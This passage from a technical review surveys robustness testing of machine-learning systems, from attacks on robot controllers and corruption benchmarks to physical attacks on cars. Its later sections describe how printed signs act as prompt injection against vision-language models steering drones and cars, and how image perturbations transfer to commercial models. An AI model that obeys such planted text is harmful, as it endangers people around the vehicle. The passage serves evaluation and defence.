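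People did worse than a learned attacker. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over a simulated robot run by the simple controller, using joysticks, and only three succeeded. The fastest of the three took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker limited to similar information and speed. Five minutes is very little practice, but people also missed the KataGo attack for years, until they learned it from a trained attacker.

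Retraining worked better here than in Go. Shi and colleagues exposed the contest controller to the attacker in 5% of its training runs, and new attackers then failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. The controller followed commands about as accurately as before. This is encouraging, but it rests on one way of training attackers, and an attacker may fail because it learned badly. In an earlier experiment, the team trained the simple controller against pushes from one side only, and a new attacker used pushes from the other.

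An evaluator can also use attacks to measure how robust a controller is, by lowering the attack's force limit until the robot stays up. By this measure, training with random pushes helped, and further training against a learned attacker helped more.

Evaluators can test motor errors the same way by altering each action after the policy outputs it. If the policy outputs a torque of 20 newton-metres for a joint, the attacker might be allowed to change it to any value from 18 to 22. Evaluators should base this limit on measurements of the real motors. Shi and colleagues criticise an earlier study of joint attacks because extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice.

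### Rearranging the environment

Some attackers act only once, before the agent starts. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which one policy controls two characters who make and deliver soup. The attacker may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. A budget limits the number of changes, and the resulting state must be one that could arise in normal play.

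To choose the changes, Wang and Liu recorded normal games and used the policy's gradient to estimate how much each added object would reduce the probability of the usual actions. They then combined the objects with the largest estimated effects. These changes significantly reduced the rewards of common agents, and existing robust training methods, designed for other kinds of attack, didn't protect well against them. Ordinary adversarial training can fail too, because an agent that gets no reward in the altered kitchen has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu first taught the agent to act in the altered kitchen roughly as it would in the normal one, before training it on rewards. This made it much more robust.

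Their attack adds up the objects' separate effects, so it can miss two objects that are harmless alone but harmful together. For small budgets, an evaluator can try every possible placement. A kitchen with ten empty counters and two kinds of object has 20 possible single changes and 180 possible pairs, and playing 100 games from each of the 200 starting positions takes 20,000 games. Apart from chance variation, this gives the true worst case. The evaluator should also check that a good agent could still do well from each position, since an onion that blocks the only useful counter makes the task harder for any agent.

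In 2025, Gu, Shi and colleagues published Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks that can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions and environment. They found serious weaknesses in both the standard and the robust algorithms they tested. Since protection against one disturbance often doesn't extend to another, developers should compare algorithms on the disturbances their own agent will face rather than rely on an overall ranking.

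### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what a real adversary, or plain bad luck, could change.

| Agent | What the attacker controls | What counts as a failure | What a pass leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game player | An opponent's legal moves | Losing to an opponent that weak players beat | Attacks that a longer or different training run would find |
| Walking robot | Pushes, commands and sensor errors together, within measured limits | A fall or a damaging collision | Terrain, loads and faults outside those limits |
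| Driving policy | How nearby cars and pedestrians move | A crash that the policy could have avoided | Road users and objects missing from the simulator |

To test a game-playing agent, the evaluator should train several attackers from different starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack only after starting from an early attacker that hadn't yet learned to capture rings. For a robot, the evaluator should repeat a few of the most damaging simulated attacks on the hardware.

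Failure needs the most careful definition in driving, because neither side has to lose. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task like this. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the attacker makes a pedestrian step out 15 metres ahead and the car has no room to swerve, every policy fails, so the crash can't be used to judge the policy being tested.

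## Testing ordinary changes in images and scenes

A classifier can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and training data that no attacker caused, such as bad weather, a new camera or an object in an unusual place. To test for this, evaluators run the model on a fixed set of changed images or scenes and average the results. They don't have to search for a worst case, so the test takes little computation and gradient masking can't distort it. But a good score shows robustness only to the kinds of change that the designers included.

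Robustness to small-norm attacks only partly carries over to these changes. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to cope better with noise and with small differences between video frames. They do much worse in fog, and on ImageNet their lower clean accuracy can cancel out the benefit.

### Corrupted copies of a test set

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, fog, snow, frost, reduced contrast and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set.

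Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error and its mean are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

Suppose there are only two corruptions, noise and fog. On noise, a model's error rates at the five severities are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, which add up to 200. AlexNet's add up to 300, so the model's corruption error is 200/300, or 67%. On fog, the totals are 200 and 250, which gives 80%. The mean corruption error is the average of the two, 73%. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

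A model can lower its mean corruption error just by being more accurate on clean images. Croce and colleagues list average accuracies on ImageNet-C of 21.1% for AlexNet and 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 makes about 77% as many errors. But ResNet-50 falls further from its clean accuracy, by 37.2 points compared with AlexNet's 35.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative score that first subtracts each model's clean error.

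Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on distortions similar to those in the test. NoisyMix, which injects noise during training, raises ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.5% to 53.3%, but three of the 15 test corruptions are types of noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 finding that some training augmentations worked only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. Partly to catch such overfitting, Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to RobustBench in 2022. Its 12 corruptions include low light, camera flash, video compression and errors in focus. ImageNet-3DCC uses each scene's geometry, so fog can thicken with distance instead of covering the picture evenly.

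Averaging accuracy over severities can hide a sudden collapse. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model that outperforms another at one severity may lose its advantage when the shift gets slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models have this weakness too. An evaluator should therefore plot accuracy against severity, just as they would plot it against perturbation budget.

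### New photographs

Other tests use unmodified photographs. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues repeated the process used to collect ImageNet's test set, with new pictures from Flickr. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled pictures and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, and all of them were less accurate than on the original ImageNet images. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images aren't simply harder to recognise.

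ImageNet-A scores need more careful interpretation because of how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while scores rise steeply among more accurate models. A small gain in ordinary accuracy can therefore look like a large gain in robustness.

To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the old one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this prediction:

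$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the old set to 75% on the new one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with those old-set accuracies typically get 68% and 80% on the new set, the first model's effective robustness is +7 points and the second's is −4, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the new set. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on the new set when a robustness method is added. A useful method should raise both measures.

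Unlike these test sets, *OOD-CV* (2021) isolates what makes a picture difficult. It uses real photographs sorted by a single factor, such as the object's shape, texture or surroundings, or the weather, so an evaluator can find out which factor causes the errors.

### Does robustness to attacks carry over?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including corruptions, PGD attacks and seven natural shifts. They found that robustness on altered images transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Most robustness methods gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it added only about one or two points on ImageNetV2 and similar datasets, and one network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

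Adversarial training did help on video. For each frame that a model should recognise, Taori and colleagues scored the model on the worst of the surrounding frames, which look almost the same to a person. This is the natural shift most like a small-norm attack. Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than expected, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s started with lower accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, and were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames.

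Results on corrupted images depend on the type of corruption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), by Yin and colleagues, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noise but reduced it on fog and contrast changes. They explained this by spatial frequency, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across a picture and high frequencies are fine detail. Pixel noise is rich in high frequencies, while fog mostly changes the low ones. They added noise of one frequency at a time and measured the errors. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises the result as showing that ordinary networks are sensitive to everything except low frequencies, while adversarially trained ones are sensitive to low frequencies.

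Adversarially trained networks can do much worse than an ordinary network on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%.

Averages over all the corruptions are more favourable to adversarial training, at least on CIFAR-10. These figures come from RobustBench's corruption leaderboards:

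| Data | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial in ℓ∞, extra photographs | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial in ℓ2, extra photographs | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer ResNet | Random Gaussian noise | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.7% | 39.5% |
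| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial in ℓ∞ | 68.6% | 36.1% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison favors adversarial training because the two adversarially trained networks are larger than the ordinary one and trained on extra photographs. A much smaller network trained with random noise did better than the ℓ∞ network. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network scores lower than the ordinary one even though it is wider. Both keep a little over half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, so most of the difference between them was already present on clean images.

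Robustness to corruptions such as bad weather gives almost no protection against attacks, so a developer worried about both has to test for both. CARD-Deck, the classifier at the top of the CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard, gets 92.8% of corrupted images right. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *OODRobustBench* with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 1.0%.

### Attacking images that have already changed

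Robust accuracy is usually measured on images much like the training data, but an attacker could also alter images that differ from it, such as foggy photographs. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking 706 models on ordinary test images, new photographs and corrupted copies of the test images, using the same norm and limit on perturbation size throughout. Each model needed 80 evaluations, so they replaced AutoAttack with an attack that is about 32 times faster and gave similar results in their checks.

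Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained in ℓ∞, 20 points for those trained in ℓ2 and 27 points for ImageNet models. These are Wang and colleagues' large 2023 network, which ranked first on ordinary images, and a network from 2020 that trained with a cheap one-step attack:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy, usual images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, usual images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
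|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| 18-layer ResNet, 2020 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

Some of the fall occurs because the shift alone makes the classifier mislabel some images, but the images it still labels correctly also become easier to attack. Of the images that the 2023 network labels correctly before the attack, it still labels about 76% correctly under attack on the usual test set, compared with 58% on the shifted images.

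Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on the usual test brings diminishing returns, because the most robust models lose the most points under shift. But the 2023 network keeps 63% of its robust accuracy under shift, compared with 58% for the older one. It loses more points mainly because it started with higher robust accuracy.

For most shifts, a model's robust accuracy on shifted images has a roughly linear relationship with its robust accuracy on ordinary ones, so the second predicts the first well. According to the OODRobustBench website, RobustBench had reported such a trend earlier, but for only three shifts and 39 models. Some shifts and models are exceptions. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 30 points in fog and 32 points under changed contrast, and on ImageNet, ten more points on the usual test brought only about one more point in fog. One defence, HAT, lost 46 points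 on images with Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It ranked 22nd on the usual test, but 57th when Li, Wang and colleagues included shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues extend the lines to estimate that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images in ℓ∞ and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These limits are rough because the best CIFAR-10 network reaches 71% on ordinary images, so the line extends 29 points past the data, and the models that depart from the trend are mostly the strong ones. Most of the techniques the team tried, including extra data and larger networks, didn't lift models far above the line.

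### Large pretrained models

ImageNet-C was a fair test when models trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many current models train on billions of web pictures, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones, so a high score may only mean that the model has seen such corruptions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found examples in LAION, a large web dataset, by searching for the names of the corruptions.

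Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The other four displace strips of the image, break it into bent vertical lines, scatter geometric shapes over it, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", have 273 photographs each, which makes 131,040 images across six distortions at five strengths.

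Models could score poorly on a hard test because its distortions have destroyed the information in the pictures. To check, Li, Klein and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and trained it further on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the pictures remain recognisable in principle. The researchers don't recommend such training as a defence, because the benchmark would no longer test unfamiliar changes.

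Researchers compared 58 models with 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best model did about as well as the best person on mosaics, displaced strips and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images.

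The result does not show that any single model sees better than people do. Li, Klein and colleagues picked the best model separately for each condition, from a larger pool than the people. The participants also had little time and couldn't study difficult pictures for longer. Still, picking the best model each time is unlikely to fully explain leads as large as those on stickers and geometric shapes.

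Models and people also made different mistakes. Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on an image, scaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Between people and models, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. If two observers are each right on 80% of images, they agree on 68% by chance, and a value of 0.4 means they agree on about 81%. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models use cues such as the background.

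Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied how much robustness improves with larger datasets and models. They tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Despite the title, their "attacks" are mostly corruptions and masks: random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, manipulated objects, ImageNet-C, and artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. None uses gradients, so the results can't be compared with RobustBench's attack scores.

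The study measured the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after a change. On average, this share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. At that rate, going from 100 million to a billion images would lower it from about 30% to 27%. The share fell by an average of 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

Even that small gain may have little to do with the data. Larger models usually train on more images, so each trend includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a gain of only 0.5 points, while the same increase in model size was still associated with a gain of 12.5. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost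 as well. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so these trends don't predict how enlarging one model's dataset would affect its robustness.

In a small test with geometric masks, six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength, while the best model got about 13% of the images wrong under the heaviest mask. This looks like the opposite of the LAION-C result, but people had no time limit in this test, and Zimmerli and colleagues compared them with only five models, not including DINOv2-G. Further training on the masks brought a ResNet-50 close to human accuracy. It also handled masks with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours.

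### Robots in changed scenes

To test agents, evaluators change the scene and measure how often the agent completes its task. LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 benchmark, does this for simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. It varies the layout of the objects, the camera's position, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the camera image. Policies that had completed about 95% of the original tasks completed less than 30% under modest changes, and were especially sensitive to changes in the camera's position and the robot's starting position.

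Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect, but further tests suggested that the policies tended to ignore the instructions altogether. An evaluator can check for this by giving the robot an instruction for a different task. If it still performs the original task, its robustness to wording doesn't show that it understands instructions. LIBERO-PRO, another 2025 variant of the same benchmark, found policies that kept reaching for an object after something irrelevant had replaced it. It also found success rates that fell from over 90% to zero.

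Most of these policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, which may explain some of their sensitivity to the starting position. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations has rarely seen the arm in the wrong place, while a reinforcement-learning agent gets into such situations through its own mistakes and can learn to recover. The figures are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement-learning agents.

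Reinforcement-learning agents that act on camera images have shown similar problems. The Distracting Control Suite (2021) varies the background, colours and camera position in standard simulated control tasks. Agents of the time performed poorly, and combining several changes reduced performance more than expected from their separate effects.

Evaluators should therefore test combinations too, but the number of episodes grows quickly. Seven factors form 21 pairs, so testing each pair for 100 episodes requires 2,100 episodes. With 100 episodes per condition, an evaluator can detect a fall from 95% to 30%, but a fall from 95% to 90% could still be chance. Detecting differences that small requires many more episodes.

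## Testing physical attacks on complete systems

A physical attack alters an object instead of an image file. The attacker prints a sticker or projects a pattern, and the camera on a car or drone records it. The evaluator then has to measure whether the camera's software makes a mistake and whether the vehicle does anything dangerous as a result.

### From an image file to a road

An attacker has much less control on a road than in a digital attack, where every pixel value reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker set it. A printer can't reproduce every colour, sunlight and shade change the printed colours, and the camera adds noise and blur. As a car approaches a sign, the sign takes up more of the image and the viewing angle changes.

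Attackers deal with changes in size, angle and lighting much as they deal with random defences, by averaging over many random draws. In each draw, they put the pattern on the object, then resize, rotate and relight the result. They look for the pattern that does the most damage on average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The attacker usually limits the pattern's area, not how much each pixel changes, so a sticker can have any colours the printer can produce. Some attackers interfere with the camera itself. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to disturb an image stabiliser's sensors, which blurs the picture.

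Other parts of a vehicle can also limit the effect of a classifier's error. A tracker combines detections from many frames, radar or lidar (laser ranging) readings may conflict with the camera's, and the planning software may brake for some other reason. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake.

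Component success is the share of images in which the attacked part, such as a sign detector, gives the wrong output. System success is the share of runs in which the whole vehicle does what the attacker wants, such as driving past the stop line. Suppose a car films a stop sign for 100 frames on each of ten approaches, and a sticker makes the detector miss the sign in 70 frames each time, so component success is 70%. If the detector sees the sign in the other 30 frames early enough for the car to brake, the car stops all ten times and system success is 0%.

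Most early studies measured whether attacks succeeded against individual components rather than complete systems. Three attacks on stop signs became standard: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Their own papers reported success rates of about 64%, 61% and 99%. A few teams went beyond testing components. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that Sato and colleagues designed road-surface patches that made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

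### Stop signs and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the three stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs and filmed them along a car's path, at distances from 45 to 4 metres. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often a detector missed the sign. They then drove a simulated car with realistic tracking, planning and control software, and deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

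The tests covered five pairings of an attack with a detector, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks' component-level success rates ranged from 5% to 71%, but the car never ran the stop sign.

The attacks mostly worked at distances that don't determine whether the car can stop in time. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. Some driving software, such as Baidu's Apollo, stops tracking an object only after six missed frames in a row. If each frame is independent, the chance of six misses in a row at that detection rate is about one in a million. An attack that hid the sign in 98% of frames would cause six misses in a row 89% of the time.

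The gap between 71% and 0% also comes partly from how the team calculated component success. The 71% is RP2's average over all nine distance ranges against YOLO v2, an older detector. YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so in five of the nine ranges the team credited the attack with hiding a sign the detector would have missed anyway. In the other four ranges, the attack averaged 35%. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

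Wang, Luo and colleagues then improved the attacks. Earlier attackers had optimised their stickers for sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, but a sign appears small to an approaching car for much longer than it appears large. If a sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres and 240 pixels wide at 5 metres, a car moving at constant speed between those distances sees it at 30 to 60 pixels in 57% of frames, while even sampling would put only 14% of the training examples in that range. The new attacks sampled sizes in the proportions a car would see and left out distances at which it could no longer stop in time.

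In the six settings where the team compared old and new attacks, the old ones never caused a violation, while the new ones caused violations in 10% to 100% of runs, averaging 72%. The original result therefore had more to do with how attackers had designed their stickers than with how safe the car was.

The result also depends on the car's settings. From 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 3.4 needs about 36. The original FTE attack caused no violations with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another.

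Attacks on pedestrian detection succeeded more often than attacks on stop-sign detection. An adversarial T-shirt from an earlier paper led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and an improved version did so in 82%. With the original shirt, the collision rate averaged 7% at 25 miles per hour and 80% at 35. The detector might have missed some of these pedestrians anyway, so an evaluator should run the same test with a plain shirt.

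### Commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three attacks on four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving five combinations of car and sign. The team couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they built each attack once on each of two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. That gave 30 tests, and they repeated each one three times.

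In 28 of the 30 tests, the car displayed the right sign every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had once fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

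The risk varied by car model, so the 6.67% figure doesn't describe a typical driver's risk. On one model, two different stickers hid a stop sign on every attempt, and the team reported this to the manufacturer. In tests on the other three models, these stickers did not work. However, each test had only three runs, and an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of cases.

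While looking for an explanation, Wang, Xie and colleagues discovered that three of the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment on the approach. To make the car see a fake sign, it has to work only once. If the approach has m moments and the attack works at each with probability f, then

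$$P(\text{hide})=f^{\,m},\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-f)^{m}$$

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. The team used a more detailed version of these formulas, with measured rates for each distance, to estimate how often the published attacks would fool a car that remembers signs. The next table compares those estimates with the usual component figures, for attackers who know the detector, and adds the results from the real cars.

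| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory | Tests that worked on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign tests and the car that failed has it. The formulas also assume that misses at different moments are independent. But the sticker and detector stay the same throughout, so one miss probably makes the next more likely, which would make hiding a sign easier than the estimates suggest.

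The tests may also understate the danger because the cars drove at only 5 miles per hour, the speed limit of the rooftop car park. Suppose a car with memory can read a sign from 50 metres, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of one-second intervals. The approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. At 30 miles per hour, the approach takes less than 4 seconds and the attack succeeds 67% of the time.

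The team also did not test fake signs on the real cars, although their estimates suggest that fakes are the greater danger. With stickers transferred from another detector, they estimated a success rate of 12.4% for SIB's hiding attack and 64.2% for its fake signs. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* reports that researchers have fooled Tesla and Mobileye systems with images projected briefly onto the road or shown for a fraction of a second on a roadside billboard.

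The team counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign. This is closer to measuring success against the whole system than counting frames is, but it doesn't show whether a car would have driven through the junction.

### Stripes in front of a stereo camera

A stereo camera estimates distance from two lenses side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point shifts between them, in pixels. With focal length F in pixels, distance B between the lenses and shift d, the depth is

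$$Z=\frac{F\,B}{d}$$

Suppose F is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, so Z = 84/d. A car 21 metres ahead has a shift of 4 pixels. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, a shift of 2 or 6 matches almost as well as 4. A shift of 2 would put the car at 42 metres, and a shift of 6 would put it at 14.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can control which match the camera picks. They trace the weakness to how cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar. All of them had the same weakness, according to the University of Florida's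 *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

They also tested a complete system. At a closed test site, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car seem closer than it was. Projecting the pattern for half a second could trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour.

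These results are consistent with the ones for stop signs. Triggering emergency braking, like faking a sign, requires only a short error. To make a car hit something that seems farther away than it is, the attacker would have to keep up the error until it was too late to brake. The 20 metres is also a maximum for the camera, and it doesn't measure how often a car would crash.

Some striped patches fail to distort depth estimates. *DepthVanish* (2025) placed a plain repeating pattern 7 metres from the camera, and the estimated depth was 7.1 metres. The paper then optimised the pattern's structure to make the attack work. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead wraps an object in a printed texture that blends it into the background. In a full driving stack, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

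An attacker can also keep an attack going by driving in front of the victim. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a screen on the lead car shows patches chosen to steer the car behind it, switching between them as the victim moves. In simulation, this diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, without breaking traffic rules. This is a strict test for a simulation, since the victim had to arrive at the wrong place.

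### Printed instructions

Some robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. Because such a model can read signs, it may treat a planted sign as an order. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) tested this in three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a driving system called DriveLM had to pick its next action, and a drone tracker called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car.

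They designed each sign in two stages:

1. A language model proposed short phrases, saw which ones worked on a set of training images, and proposed more.
2. An optimiser chose the best phrase together with the colours of the letters and, in two of the tasks, the background.

Neither stage needed access to the target model's weights. The wording mattered most, but colour could also matter a great deal. In the landing task, the best phrases worked against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% of the time in optimised colours.

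The table shows the share of images for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows use images not used in the optimisation, and the last uses photographs from a small robot car with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead. InternVL is a much smaller model with public weights.

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
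| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |

On the images used for optimisation, GPT-4o's rates were 72.8%, 81.8% and 92.0%. (The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking, which don't match the paper's results table.) InternVL's results make sense only alongside the no-attack column, because it gave the attacker's answer to a third of the driving images without any sign, so the attack added only 18 points.

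Most of these rates measure component success, because an attack counted as successful if the model gave the wrong answer about an image. The exception is a test in which a simulated drone flew the whole landing. Without a sign, the drone always chose the safe roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. That rate is higher than the one for single images, so flying the full approach didn't protect the drone.

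GPT-4o often detected the danger and went ahead anyway. With the robot car, it identified the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then interpreted the words "PROCEED ONWARD" on the vehicle in front to mean that going forward was safe. Better object recognition wouldn't have prevented this error. Filtering out all text would have, but a vehicle has to obey some signs, including temporary ones.

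None of the tests involved a production car. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that the attack would matter only for a vehicle that relied entirely on one such model. Mobileye says its own system combines several models with separate safety checks. A source at a self-driving company told him that vision-language models have not yet had sole control of a production car.

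Both have an interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable for a sign that directs a car into pedestrians, since radar or lidar would still detect the people. It is weaker for a sign that sends a car the wrong way down an empty street, because there is no obstacle to detect. The car would need a map or a record of how other drivers behave there, and Mobileye says it uses both.

### Altered images and commercial vision-language models

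Attackers can also develop small pixel changes on public substitute models and transfer them to commercial vision-language models. Tests of these attacks use digital images, so they leave out printing, distance and changing light.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports attack success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Earlier attacks reached at most 45% on the two OpenAI models and 85% to 87% on the Claude model. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable, and an attack's success rate on one model is a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

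The rates depend heavily on what counts as success. For the same attack on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strictest of three keyword-matching scores was only 0.48. The model's description usually moved far enough toward the attacker's target to count as a success, but about half the time it missed some of the target's details. A rough error may be enough to make a photo filter miss a banned object, so the stricter score matters mainly when an attacker wants a specific false description.

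*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) alters both a picture and its caption, then asks the model whether they match. One older attack succeeded on 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano, but on 33% with GPT-5 Nano and 47% with GPT-5 Mini. The paper concludes that the GPT-5 models are more robust. However, if the altered caption no longer describes the picture, "no match" is the right answer, so some of the attack's successes may not be model errors.

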